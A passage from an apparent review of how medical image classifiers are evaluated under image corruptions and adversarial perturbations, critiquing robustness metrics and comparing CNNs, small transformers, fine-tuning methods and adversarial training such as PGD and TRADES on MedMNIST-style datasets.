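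BE can't show which corruptions do the most damage to a given network, because it measures the network's errors relative to AlexNet's. Di Salvo and colleagues say that the task-specific corruptions, such as bubbles and black corners, have the least impact on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and the transformer, citing low BE values for that family. But DenseNet-121's BE of 78 only means that it made about 78% as many errors as AlexNet on those corruptions. If AlexNet did very badly, DenseNet-121 may have done badly too. For the transformer, even the BE values don't support the claim, since its BE is 71 for the task-specific corruptions and lowest for noise, at 50.

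The published table doesn't report the spread over the three seeds. The transformer's lead is large enough that the omission probably doesn't matter there, but it's hard to know whether VGG16's BE of 93 is reliably better than AlexNet's 100.

### High retention from a weak start

Some researchers report retention, the corrupted score divided by the clean score. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero found that ABMIL, a small network that combines parts of an image using learned weights, retained 0.96 of its clean score on average over seven MedMNIST sets. Their main model, ZACH-ViT, retained 0.92, but they point out that ABMIL had a lower clean score to begin with.

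The problem is easiest to see on OCTMNIST, where the score is macro-F1, the average of the classes' F1 scores. A class's F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of its images that the network classifies correctly and the share of the network's answers for that class that are correct.

| OCTMNIST | Clean macro-F1 | Corrupted macro-F1 | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABMIL | 0.219 | 0.217 | 0.99 |
| ZACH-ViT | 0.304 | 0.255 | 0.84 |

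The OCTMNIST test set has four equally common classes, so random guessing gives a macro-F1 of about 0.25. ABMIL retained 99% of its score on the corrupted images, but that score was no better than guessing to begin with. ZACH-ViT lost much more of its score but still scored higher than ABMIL on the corrupted images, though hardly better than guessing.

A classifier that gives the same answer for every image gets a perfect retention of 1 and a perfect rBE of 0, because corruption can't change its answers.

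Retention is misleading for AUC as well, because guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. A classifier whose AUC falls from 0.80 to 0.50 has lost all its ability to rank patients, but its retention is 0.63. Subtracting 0.5 from both scores before dividing would give a fairer value of 0.

### Accuracy below a constant answer

The largest class in DermaMNIST is "nevus", the medical name for a mole, and a model that always predicts "nevus" gets 66.9% accuracy. *Promise and Limits of Cross-Architecture Knowledge Distillation for Lightweight Medical Vision Transformers* compares its small transformer, LiteMed-ViT, with three compact CNNs on corrupted versions of these images. At severity 5, all three CNNs scored below 66.9%. Their mean corrupted accuracies, between 69.2% and 70.8%, don't show this because they include higher scores at milder severities.

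Plain accuracy can also hide a complete failure on the rarer classes. LiteMed-ViT classified 74.3% of the clean images correctly. If a corruption made it classify every image as a nevus, its accuracy would fall by only 7.4 points, even though it would miss every melanoma. Balanced accuracy would show the failure much more clearly, falling from 42.5% to 14.3%.

A classifier with an accuracy below 66.9% may still be useful. The LiteMed-ViT paper also reports results for a different rule for turning the same trained networks' outputs into answers, one that corrects for how common each class is. On the clean images, this rule raised the share of melanomas recognised from 31% to 56%, or about 57 more of the 223. It also misclassified about 196 more nevi, so accuracy fell by 4.8 points. Many doctors would accept that exchange for a screening tool despite the lower accuracy, since missing a melanoma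 is usually worse than examining a harmless mole.

### High AUC and low accuracy

Suppose a classifier gives eight patients the probabilities of disease below, and darkening the images halves each probability. The order of the probabilities stays the same, so the AUC doesn't change.

| Images | Four patients with the disease | Four patients without it | AUC | Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
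| Clean | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 1 | 100% |
| Darkened | 0.45, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 | 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 1 | 50% |

In the darkened images, the classifier misses all four cases.

If a hospital's machine darkened every image in this way, staff could lower the threshold to 0.25 and the classifier would again be right every time. They would need some labelled images from the machine to find that threshold. If only some images came out dark, no single threshold would work for both clean and dark images, because two healthy patients with clean images have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.30, as high as those of some diseased patients with dark ones. A high AUC for one corruption at one severity therefore means that adjusting the threshold could restore accuracy if every image were corrupted in the same way, but the classifier might still fail without that adjustment.

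With more than two classes, the network usually answers with the class that has the highest probability. The AUC then typically measures how well the network ranks images of each class above all other images, averaged over the classes. It can be very high even when many answers are wrong. A ResNet-18 trained by Di Salvo and colleagues had an AUC of 0.978 on the corrupted BloodMNIST images, while the ResNet-18 with an mCA of 72.5% got more than a quarter of its corrupted BloodMNIST images wrong. Part of this contrast may arise because the two networks were trained separately and tested at different image sizes. But AUC and accuracy can also differ for a single network on clean images, as with the ResNet-18 for which Zhang and colleagues report an AUC of 0.985 and an accuracy of 90.7% on PathMNIST.

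Di Salvo and colleagues use balanced error to compare architectures but AUC to compare ways of training on altered images. A four-point gain in AUC is therefore not comparable with a four-point difference in their architecture table.

### Probabilistic robustness

The scores so far count correct answers over a fixed collection of corrupted images. Probabilistic robustness starts from a single image and is the chance that a random perturbation leaves the classifier's answer correct. For an image x with the label y,

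$$\text{PR}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim P}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)=y\}\big]$$

P is the distribution of the perturbation δ, whose size is usually limited. The expression in bold is 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A tester could estimate PR by applying 100 random blurs to an X-ray and counting the correct answers. If 40 are correct, the estimate is 40%.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, average this quantity only over the images that the network classifies correctly when they are clean. They argue that keeping a wrong answer under perturbation is not a useful kind of robustness. They also found that the code for an earlier method had counted misclassified images in a related score, and they corrected this in their own experiments. But leaving these images out again favours networks with low clean accuracy. A network that gets only the easiest half of the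 clean images right is tested on easier images than one that gets 95% right, so the clean accuracy has to be reported with the PR.

The result also depends heavily on P, so a PR means very little without a description of the perturbations. *PRBench* includes a ResNet-18 trained in the standard way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Its PR was 97.6% under uniform noise limited to 0.03, 47.1% under uniform noise limited to 0.12, and 30.6% under Gaussian noise limited to 0.12. The same network's accuracy was 0% under a 20-step adversarial search for the worst case.

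An average PR of 98% could mean that every image fails 2% of the time or that 2% of the images always fail, so *PRBench* also measures the share of images whose PR is above a chosen level. For the CIFAR-10 network, with the limit of 0.03, about 90% of the correctly classified images had a PR of at least 99%. The other 10% must therefore account for at least three-fifths of all the failures. The difference matters in a hospital because taking a second picture would help with occasional random failures, but much less with a patient whose images fail nearly every time.

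In 2026, Zhang and colleagues applied the *PRBench* protocol to two networks on PathMNIST. The table gives the results, in per cent, for the blur and colour corruptions.

| Corruption | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 40.20 | 40.74 |
| Increased brightness | 62.84 | 67.91 |
| Defocus blur | 66.03 | 72.32 |
| Decreased brightness | 76.83 | 77.03 |
| Saturation | 77.03 | 76.89 |

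Under motion blur, both networks correctly classified only about 40% of the images they had classified correctly without it. For ResNet-18, which had a clean accuracy of 90.68%, that is 36.5% of all images. Blur may also have turned some of its wrong answers into right ones, but these make up at most 9.3% of all images. If the researchers followed the protocol exactly, ResNet-18's accuracy under motion blur was between 36.5% and 45.8%.

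Zhang and colleagues conclude that better clean performance does not necessarily bring better robustness, since ResNet-50 had higher clean scores but not consistently higher PR. The evidence for this is weak, because ResNet-50 had the higher PR in four of the five rows above and was 0.14 points lower in the fifth.

The low figure for motion blur is a clear warning about these two networks, but the paper doesn't state how strong the blurs were. It describes an evaluation on MedMNIST v2, but the only set tested was PathMNIST, so the results may not carry over to X-rays or skin images. The colour differences between tissue classes in PathMNIST could also have affected the results for brightness and saturation.

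### What to report

Each corrupted score should appear beside the clean score for the same network, image size and metric. Readers can then calculate the loss in points, the share of the clean score retained, or the ratio to another network's result.

Readers also need the score for each corruption at each severity. DermaMNIST has 75 such scores, which fit in an appendix or a data file. Readers can then drop severities or reweight corruptions to suit their clinic, which they can't do with only an mCA or a BE. For datasets with classes of unequal size, the balanced accuracy and the share of each class that the model recognises are also worth reporting.

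Several training runs are necessary because the random seed alone can change a score by more than the difference between two methods. The LiteMed-ViT paper trained each model in its main comparison four times. It counted two models as different only if a statistical test gave p < 0.05 and the means differed by more than 1.05 points, the change observed after retraining an identical model. Its 95% confidence interval for ResNet-18's clean accuracy was ±0.15 points on BloodMNIST but ±2.3 points on DermaMNIST. With three runs and the same spread, the DermaMNIST interval would be about ±3.6 points. These intervals cover only the randomness of training, not the added uncertainty from a small test set.

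Every table should include a trivial baseline scored on the same measure, such as always answering "nevus" on DermaMNIST. That baseline shows that a network with a corrupted accuracy of 65% and a balanced accuracy of 45% has still learned something about rare lesions, while one with 67% and 15% has learned almost nothing.

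## Testing models trained in the usual way

Di Salvo and colleagues used MedMNIST-C to test how five networks trained only on clean images handle corruptions such as blur and noise. A vision transformer lost 6.9 points of balanced accuracy, while the four CNNs lost between 14.6 and 20.4 points. The transformer's architecture may explain its smaller loss, but pretraining, fine-tuning method and the number of training images could matter as much. Later experiments vary all of these factors, though seldom one at a time.

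### A small transformer against four CNNs

LiteMed-ViT, the very small transformer in *Promise and Limits of Cross-Architecture Knowledge Distillation for Lightweight Medical Vision Transformers*, has 0.234 million parameters. It learned by knowledge distillation, that is, from both the labels and the probabilities that a larger, already trained network gave for each image. This teacher was a ResNet-18 with 48 times as many parameters. The paper compares LiteMed-ViT with its teacher and three compact CNNs on BloodMNIST, DermaMNIST and PathMNIST. All four CNNs, including the teacher, started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, whereas LiteMed-ViT started from random weights.

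The table gives accuracy on two of the sets, in per cent, averaged over four training runs. The last column is the mean corrupted accuracy.

| Set | Network | Clean | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 | Mean, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BloodMNIST | ResNet-18 | 96.29 | 89.59 | 69.72 | 58.81 | 72.47 |
| BloodMNIST | LiteMed-ViT | 95.05 | above 89.59 | 72.95 | 63.01 | 75.59 |
| PathMNIST | ResNet-18 | 90.63 | 85.79 | 80.44 | 70.15 | 79.11 |
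| PathMNIST | LiteMed-ViT | 89.15 | 84.84 | 79.49 | 68.38 | 77.99 |

On clean blood cell images, ResNet-18 was 1.2 points more accurate than LiteMed-ViT. At severity 1, ResNet-18's accuracy fell by 6.7 points, and LiteMed-ViT was more accurate at this and every other severity.

On PathMNIST, ResNet-18 stayed ahead, and both networks kept about 87% of their clean accuracy. ResNet-18's mean lead of 1.1 points only just exceeds the developers' threshold of 1.05 points. On DermaMNIST, the difference was too small to count, but LiteMed-ViT declined more slowly, losing 4.7 points from severity 1 to 5, while ResNet-18 lost 7.4.

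The next table shows the mean corrupted accuracy of all five networks, in per cent.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | BloodMNIST | DermaMNIST | PathMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.18 | 72.47 | 72.35 | 79.11 |
| MobileNetV3-Small | 1.53 | 66.00 | 69.18 | 73.25 |
| SqueezeNet 1.1 | 0.73 | 72.78 | 70.75 | 75.27 |
| ShuffleNet V2 | 0.35 | 66.30 | 70.28 | 75.34 |
| LiteMed-ViT | 0.23 | 75.59 | 71.70 | 77.99 |

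Size does not explain the order. MobileNetV3-Small has twice as many parameters as SqueezeNet but scored 6.8 points lower on corrupted blood cells.

The transformer design may not explain it either, because LiteMed-ViT differs from the CNNs in several other ways and also contains convolutional layers. One difference that may matter is normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network. Most modern CNNs use batch normalisation, which during testing relies on averages collected from the training images. If a corruption makes an image much brighter, those averages no longer fit. LiteMed-ViT uses group normalisation, which computes its averages from the test image itself, and its developers name this as an advantage under corruption.

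Some of the CNN results fit this explanation. SqueezeNet, which has no batch normalisation in its standard version, did about as well as the much larger ResNet-18 on corrupted blood-cell images and far better than the other two compact CNNs. In the experiment by Di Salvo and colleagues, VGG16 and AlexNet, which also lack it in their standard versions, lost fewer points than ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, which normally use it. But SqueezeNet lost more accuracy on PathMNIST than any of the other four networks, so normalisation can't explain all the results. Training the same network once with each kind of normalisation would test this directly.

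Ordinary augmentation may have affected the scores too. For PathMNIST, the LiteMed-ViT developers randomly varied the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images by up to 30%, so that networks would not rely on the strength of the stain. For BloodMNIST, they only flipped and rotated the images. The two sets share 11 corruptions, five of which change brightness, contrast or saturation. ResNet-18 lost 11.5 points on PathMNIST and 23.8 on BloodMNIST. The two sets also differ in their images and classes, so the colour changes in training may account for only part of this gap.

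These scores are all for 28-pixel images. In a separate experiment with clean DermaMNIST images, ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 77.4% at 28 pixels to 90.0% at 224, while LiteMed-ViT's stayed between 71.7% and 73.6%. Part of that rise may come from lesions that appear in both the training and test sets, since Abhishek and colleagues measured a gain of only 0.9 points on DermaMNIST-E, which avoids this overlap. The developers did not test corrupted images at larger sizes, so LiteMed-ViT's advantage on blood cells may disappear at 224 pixels.

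### Fifty training images per class

Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero compared four small networks on scarce data, training each from scratch on 50 images per class (100 images in total for BreastMNIST and 400 for BloodMNIST). They repeated this with five random seeds on each of seven datasets. A standard transformer records where each patch lies in the image. Their ZACH-ViT omits this information because they expected position to help little when signs of disease can appear anywhere. Minimal-ViT is a more conventional small transformer. TransMIL and ABMIL both treat an image as a collection of parts, but only TransMIL uses a transformer to relate the parts to one another.

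They tested the networks on clean images, on their own five general corruptions and under two adversarial attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel once, by the full permitted amount, in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes ten smaller steps, much like the search by Finlayson and colleagues. The permitted change ranged from 1/255 to 8/255. The table shows each network's rank among the four, averaged over the seven sets; lower is better.

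| Network | Clean | Corrupted | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZACH-ViT | 1.57 | 1.57 | 2.00 | 2.29 |
| TransMIL | 1.71 | 2.00 | 2.43 | 2.86 |
| ABMIL | 3.29 | 3.14 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Minimal-ViT | 3.43 | 3.29 | 2.57 | 2.86 |

ZACH-ViT's lead over TransMIL on corrupted images depends on using ranks. On PneumoniaMNIST their AUCs were 0.775 and 0.774, with standard deviations of about 0.01 over the five runs, yet this difference moves each network by a full rank. Averaging the seven scores instead puts TransMIL slightly ahead, at 0.472 against 0.468. That average is crude because it mixes AUC on two sets with macro-F1 on the other five, but the evidence for either network is weak if the winner depends on how the scores are summarized. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero warn that many of the differences are small and that they ran no significance tests.

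The four networks ranked in the same order on clean and corrupted images, so clean performance was a good guide to performance under ordinary corruption in this experiment. The order changed under PGD, which tests the worst case. ABMIL moved from third place to first, but this meant little because every network failed badly. ZACH-ViT's AUC on PneumoniaMNIST was 0.813 on clean images, 0.775 on corrupted ones and 0.231 under PGD, which is far worse than guessing.

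The comparison includes no standard CNN or pretrained network. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero also did not retrain ZACH-ViT with position information, so its scores can't show whether leaving out that information made it more robust.

### Pretraining and the choice of fine-tuning method

Developers who have few medical images usually start from a network pretrained on other images. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging* (2024) measured how much this helps on clean images. On BloodMNIST, mean accuracy was 80.2% with random starting weights and 88.4% with ImageNet weights. These means also include networks that had learned their features from a different medical dataset. For photographs, *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuned pretrained networks were more robust to distribution shift than networks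 trained from scratch.

LiteMed-ViT, an apparent counterexample, beat four pretrained CNNs on corrupted blood-cell images without any pretraining of its own. But it learned from a pretrained teacher, so it may have gained some of the benefit of pretraining indirectly.

In *MoPET*, Doerrich, Würtinger and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of adapting three pretrained transformers to each of the twelve 2D MedMNIST sets. The transformers, with about 86 million parameters each, were CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and DINO and DINOv3, which learned from unlabelled images. They adapted the models on clean images without augmentation, using three random seeds.

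End-to-end fine-tuning adjusts every parameter. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the pretrained parameters and learns a small correction. Where the original network multiplies its input x by a matrix W, the adapted network computes

$$Wx+BAx$$

and training changes only the matrices A and B. If W has 768 rows and 768 columns, it contains 589,824 numbers. At rank 8, A has 8 rows and B has 8 columns, so together they contain 12,288 numbers, about 2% as many. BOFT learns a restricted kind of rotation of the pretrained matrices, and FourierFT builds its correction from a small number of wave patterns. AdaptFormer adds small trainable layers beside the frozen ones.

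For the corruption test, the researchers gave each test image one random MedMNIST-C corruption at a random severity, or left it unchanged. They used the same random choices for every method. The table shows the results for DINOv3, averaged over the twelve sets. The last column is the clean accuracy minus the loss.

| Method | Parameters trained | Clean accuracy (%) | Points lost | Corrupted accuracy (%) |
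|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 296,000 | 88.97 | 5.02 | 83.95 |
| BOFT | 103,000 | 88.62 | 6.51 | 82.11 |
| End-to-end | 86 million | 86.50 | 4.52 | 81.98 |
| FourierFT | 1,400 | 86.72 | 6.59 | 80.13 |
| AdaptFormer | 1.2 million | 79.82 | 29.91 | 49.91 |

End-to-end fine-tuning lost the least accuracy, but LoRA was two points more accurate on the corrupted images because it had started higher. With CLIP and DINO, LoRA lost the least accuracy (6.19 and 6.14 points) and was also the most accurate on the corrupted images. It differed significantly from every other method in pairwise tests on the corrupted images. These tests appear to compare accuracy on those images, so they support LoRA as the best choice for them but don't establish that it loses less accuracy than the alternatives.

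The choice of pretrained network mattered much less. No two of the three networks differed significantly on the corrupted data after correction for multiple comparisons. The number of trained parameters doesn't predict the loss either, since AdaptFormer trains four times as many as LoRA, while FourierFT trains about 200 times fewer.

Most of AdaptFormer's loss of 29.91 points must come from sets it had learned well, such as BloodMNIST, where its clean accuracy was 96.5%. It had barely learned two of the other sets, and a model that gives nearly the same answer for every image has little accuracy to lose. Its clean accuracy on BreastMNIST was 73.3%, about the same as always giving the more common answer, and on DermaMNIST it was only three points above always answering "nevus". The learning rate, which sets how much the parameters change at each step, may partly explain the loss. The researchers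 used the same rate for all four parameter-efficient methods and a rate ten times lower for end-to-end training of DINOv3. A rate chosen for AdaptFormer might have given a much smaller loss.

The averages probably understate how much the corruptions harm a network. Each dataset has between 6 and 15 corruptions, and if leaving an image unchanged was as likely as applying any one of them, between 6% and 14% of the images stayed clean. The average also includes ChestMNIST, where the scores had little room to fall because all five methods scored between 94.7% and 94.9% on clean images, close to what a model would get by always answering "no".

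LoRA's advantage may also be limited to small datasets. With DINOv3, it reached 66.8% on clean images from RetinaMNIST, which has 1,080 training images, against 55.3% for end-to-end fine-tuning. End-to-end fine-tuning was a percentage point better on PathMNIST, which has about 90,000 training images. Doerrich and colleagues' method, which combines many LoRA and BOFT corrections in one network, had the highest average clean accuracy on four selected datasets, but they did not test it on corrupted images.

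*MedFM-Robust* reports nearly the opposite for segmentation. It measures intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and correct outlines divided by the total area they cover. Under perturbations, IoU fell by an average of 0.048 after LoRA and 0.025 after full fine-tuning. Most of this difference came from SAM-Med2D, one of the two models tested. Under general perturbations such as blur and noise, its IoU fell by an average of 0.051 with LoRA and 0.019 with full fine-tuning. For the other model, MedSAM, the falls were 0.025 and 0.021, and LoRA did better on three of the five datasets.

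In both experiments, the method that fitted the clean images better also did better on corrupted ones, so the two results are partly consistent. In *MedFM-Robust*, LoRA had a lower clean IoU than full fine-tuning on every dataset, for example 0.628 against 0.826 on endoscopy images with SAM-Med2D. In the classification experiment, LoRA had the higher clean accuracy. Outlining a structure requires precise edges, which LoRA's small correction to a frozen network may not supply, whereas classification can succeed without them.

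This link between clean and corrupted performance does not hold for every pair of models. *MedFM-Robust* also tested general-purpose models, without fine-tuning, on questions about medical images. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash answered 67.0% of the questions correctly with clean images, but its accuracy fell 36.1 points, to about 31%, when the images were perturbed. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini started at 50.0% and lost only about 12% of that, ending at about 44%.

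### More clean training images

ResNet-50 was one of the least robust networks in the comparison by Di Salvo and colleagues, although it does better than AlexNet and VGG16 on ImageNet-C. They suggest that the size of the training set may partly explain this. Imam and colleagues varied this size. They started from BioMedCLIP, an existing model pretrained on 15 million biomedical images and captions, which classifies an image by comparing it with a short text for each label. They used LoRA to fine-tune its image part on 1%, 3%, 7% or 10% of the clean training images, then tested it on their MediMeta-C benchmark. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, on microscope images of blood cells.

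| Share of training images | Approximate number | Clean | Corrupted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 120 | 46.36 | 31.23 | 15.1 |
| 3% | 360 | 66.45 | 32.23 | 34.2 |
| 7% | 840 | 73.30 | 44.83 | 28.5 |
| 10% | 1,200 | 80.05 | 42.73 | 37.3 |

Over the whole range, training on more clean images raised clean accuracy by 33.7 points and corrupted accuracy by 11.5, about a third as much. The gains on corrupted images were uneven. From 1% to 3% of the data, corrupted accuracy rose by only one point, while clean accuracy rose by 20. Corrupted accuracy then rose by 12.6 points at the next step and fell by 2.1 at the last. Some of this unevenness may be chance, because the table gives a single figure for each amount of data, without any spread over repeated runs.

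Imam and colleagues report that corruption errors fell sharply with more data for chest X-rays and OCT scans but hardly changed for retinal photographs. The next table gives the accuracy, in per cent, for all five imaging methods after fine-tuning on 10% of the data.

| MediMeta images | Clean | Corrupted | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 80.05 | 42.73 | 37.3 |
| Mammograms | 60.74 | 60.64 | 0.1 |
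| Chest X-rays | 60.90 | 50.79 | 10.1 |
| Retinal photographs | 79.38 | 71.60 | 7.8 |
| OCT scans | 67.70 | 48.16 | 19.5 |

The fine-tuned model did not lose accuracy on the corrupted mammograms, almost certainly because it had failed to learn the task. Another model in the same comparison scored exactly 39.57% on the clean mammograms and under all seven corruptions, as it would if it gave every image the same label. Always giving the other of the two labels would then score 60.43%, nearly the same as the fine-tuned model. By the same reasoning, a constant answer scores about 79.1% on the retinal photographs, so the model had learned little there either. The other three rows are the informative ones, and they show losses of 10 to 37 points.

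The scores on the matching MedMNIST images are harder to interpret. On OCTMNIST, the fine-tuned model scored 46.5% on clean images and 50.5% on corrupted ones, and making the images brighter or darker raised its accuracy to 65.9%. Its clean accuracy on the other collection's OCT scans was 67.7%, which is odd because the two collections probably contain the same scans. The collections may have prepared the images differently, and some corruptions may have made the OCTMNIST images more like the model's training images. On RetinaMNIST, fine-tuning lowered clean accuracy from 18.0% to 12.8%, worse than random guessing among five classes.

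Imam and colleagues conclude that the variety of imaging methods in the training data matters more than the number of images. This remains a hypothesis, because their experiment varied the number of images but did not compare images from several imaging methods with an equal number from one method.

### Whether transformers are more robust than CNNs

The early ranking of transformers above CNNs has received surprisingly little testing on medical images. The table shows how much the experiments differ.

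| Source | Networks | Pretraining | Training images | Corruptions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Di Salvo and colleagues | Four CNNs, one transformer | ImageNet | Twelve full sets | All of MedMNIST-C | Balanced accuracy |
| LiteMed-ViT paper | Four CNNs, one small transformer | ImageNet for the CNNs only | Three full sets | All of MedMNIST-C for those sets | Accuracy |
| Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero | Three small transformers, ABMIL | None | 50 per class, seven sets | Five general ones | AUC or macro-F1 |
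| Doerrich and colleagues | Three large transformers | Large general collections | Twelve full sets | One from MedMNIST-C per image, or none | Accuracy |
| Imam and colleagues | Transformer and ResNet-50 versions | Images with text | 1% to 10% of five sets | Seven general ones | Accuracy |

Scores from different rows are not comparable, even for similar images. Under corruption, ZACH-ViT kept 94% of its clean score on BloodMNIST, LiteMed-ViT kept 80%, and the fine-tuned BioMedCLIP kept 53% on the blood cells in MediMeta. But ZACH-ViT's clean macro-F1 was only 0.597, and its test used different corruptions.

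The test protocol can greatly affect measured robustness, even when the network and clean accuracy are the same. The ResNet-18 that Zhang and colleagues tested on PathMNIST had almost the same clean accuracy as the one in the LiteMed-ViT experiment, but it kept only about 40% of its correct answers under motion blur. The ResNet-18 in the LiteMed-ViT experiment still had an average accuracy of 70.2% at severity 5. Zhang and colleagues may have used a stronger blur. The LiteMed-ViT developers shrank their images after corrupting them, which may also explain some of the difference.

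Apart from the comparison by Di Salvo and colleagues, only two experiments in the table compare a transformer directly with a CNN. In the first, LiteMed-ViT beat its ResNet-18 teacher on one dataset, lost to it narrowly on another and roughly tied on the third. The second is uninformative. Imam and colleagues describe their ResNet-50 version as less robust than the transformer, but it scored between 12.8% and 16.7% on clean blood cell images, where guessing among the eight classes gives 12.5%, so corruption could hardly lower its accuracy. It also started from a different pretrained model, MedCLIP, so its failure may have nothing to do with its architecture.

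The best-controlled evidence comes from photographs. *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) describes a 2021 experiment by Bai and colleagues, who compared a transformer and a ResNet-50 of similar capacity, trained with the same settings and augmentation. The transformer's apparent advantage against adversarial perturbations disappeared, which suggests that it had come from differences in training in earlier comparisons. Its advantage on ImageNet-C remained, so it is plausible that the architecture contributed to the transformer's lead on MedMNIST-C. However, medical training sets are much smaller than ImageNet, and the advantage may depend on the amount of data. A medical version of the experiment would give both networks the same pretraining images, augmentation and image size, and test them on all twelve sets with several seeds.

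## Testing adversarially trained models

Corruptions such as blur and noise can greatly lower the accuracy of a network trained only on clean images. Adversarial training might prevent some of this loss. A program perturbs each training image to make the network err, and training then adjusts the network to classify the perturbed image correctly. The perturbations are tiny, so training on them may not help against a strong blur. In the MNIST-C experiment, three adversarially trained networks did worse on corrupted digits than a simple CNN. Mouton and colleagues tested adversarial training on five MedMNIST sets and got the opposite result on four of them.

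### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write adversarial training as one search inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L\big(y,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and 𝔼 for the average over the training images. For each image, the inner maximization searches for the permitted perturbation δ with the highest loss. The outer minimization adjusts θ to lower the average of these losses. Setting δ to zero gives standard training.

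The usual method for the inner search is projected gradient descent (PGD). One step is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(y,f_\theta(x^{t}))\big)\Big)$$

The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel would raise the loss. Using only its sign moves every pixel by the same amount, α. The projection Π then returns any pixel outside the permitted range to the edge of that range. FGSM, the attack that Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero used, takes a single step with α equal to ε.

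If a pixel has the value 120 and ε is 4/255, the pixel may take values from 116 to 124. The search starts at a random value in that range, say 122, and moves one grey level at a time. If making the pixel brighter raises the loss at each of the first three steps, its value goes to 123, then 124, then 125, and the projection returns it to 124. Other pixels change at the same time, so the sign of this pixel's gradient may later reverse, and the search then makes it darker. After about ten steps, the program trains the network on the resulting image.

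A search like this can stop at a perturbation that is worse than its close neighbours but not the worst overall. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few test images. The searches ended at many different perturbations, but with very similar losses. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that a network trained to withstand PGD would withstand any attack that uses only gradients.

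The method is slow because each step requires the network to process the image and then compute a gradient, about as much work as an ordinary training step. Ten steps plus the parameter update take about 11 times as long as the update alone. Mouton and colleagues estimate that the method takes roughly ten times as long as standard training. For some datasets they therefore tried fewer combinations of settings for the adversarially trained networks, between 12 and 32 compared with 32 for the standard ones. If anything, this made adversarial training look slightly worse than it is.

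Adversarial training may also require a larger network. Mądry and colleagues found that withstanding strong attacks takes much more capacity than classifying clean images. Mouton and colleagues used WRN-16-8, a CNN with 16 layers, each eight times as wide as in the basic design. A compact network for a cheap hospital device might lose more accuracy on clean images or gain less robustness.

### The TRADES loss

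For their robust models, Mouton and colleagues used a form of adversarial training called TRADES. Its developers, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide a classifier's errors under attack into two kinds. On some images the classifier is already wrong without a perturbation. On others it is right, but a permitted perturbation changes its answer. TRADES has a separate term for each kind:

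$$L_{\text{TRADES}}=\underbrace{\text{CE}\big(y,f(x)\big)}_{\text{clean image}}+\beta\,\underbrace{\text{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta^{*})\big)}_{\text{stability}}$$

The cross-entropy (CE) is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class for the clean image. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how much the network's probabilities change when the perturbation δ* is added. It is zero if the probabilities stay the same, and it does not depend on the label. The weight β sets how much stability counts compared with clean accuracy.

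TRADES chooses δ* to maximize the second term. This term and its gradient are both zero at the clean image, so PGD would have no direction to follow if it started there. TRADES therefore starts the search from a copy of the image with a very small amount of added noise.

The table shows three invented two-class networks with β = 5, the value that Mouton and colleagues used.

| Network | Probability of correct class, clean | Perturbed | CE | KL | Total loss |
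|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident but fragile | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 1.24 |
| Less confident, stable | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Always 50:50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

Under standard training, which uses only the CE column, the first network has the lowest loss. Under TRADES, the second has the lowest loss, and even the uninformative third network has a lower loss than the first. A large β can therefore produce a network that is stable partly because it uses less of the information in the image.

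Zhang and colleagues measured this effect by training ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with different weights. They allowed perturbations of about 8/255 and attacked the networks with 20 steps of PGD.

| β | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3 | 26.5 |
| 1 | 87.0 | 44.7 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 50.6 |

Raising the weight from its lowest value to its highest lowered clean accuracy by 9.6 points. On handwritten digits, the same change lowered it by only about a quarter of a point, probably because digits are easier to classify. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes an artificial dataset on which a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but only adversarial training finds such a classifier. So the trade-off between accuracy and robustness isn't inevitable,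 and its size has to be measured for each kind of medical image.

### AutoAttack

A network that withstands PGD may still fail under a better attack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traces some of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and others to the cross-entropy loss. If a network gives the correct class a probability that the computer rounds to 1, the gradient of this loss is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying a network's final scores by 1,000 can cause this without changing its predictions, so a network can seem robust because it is overconfident.

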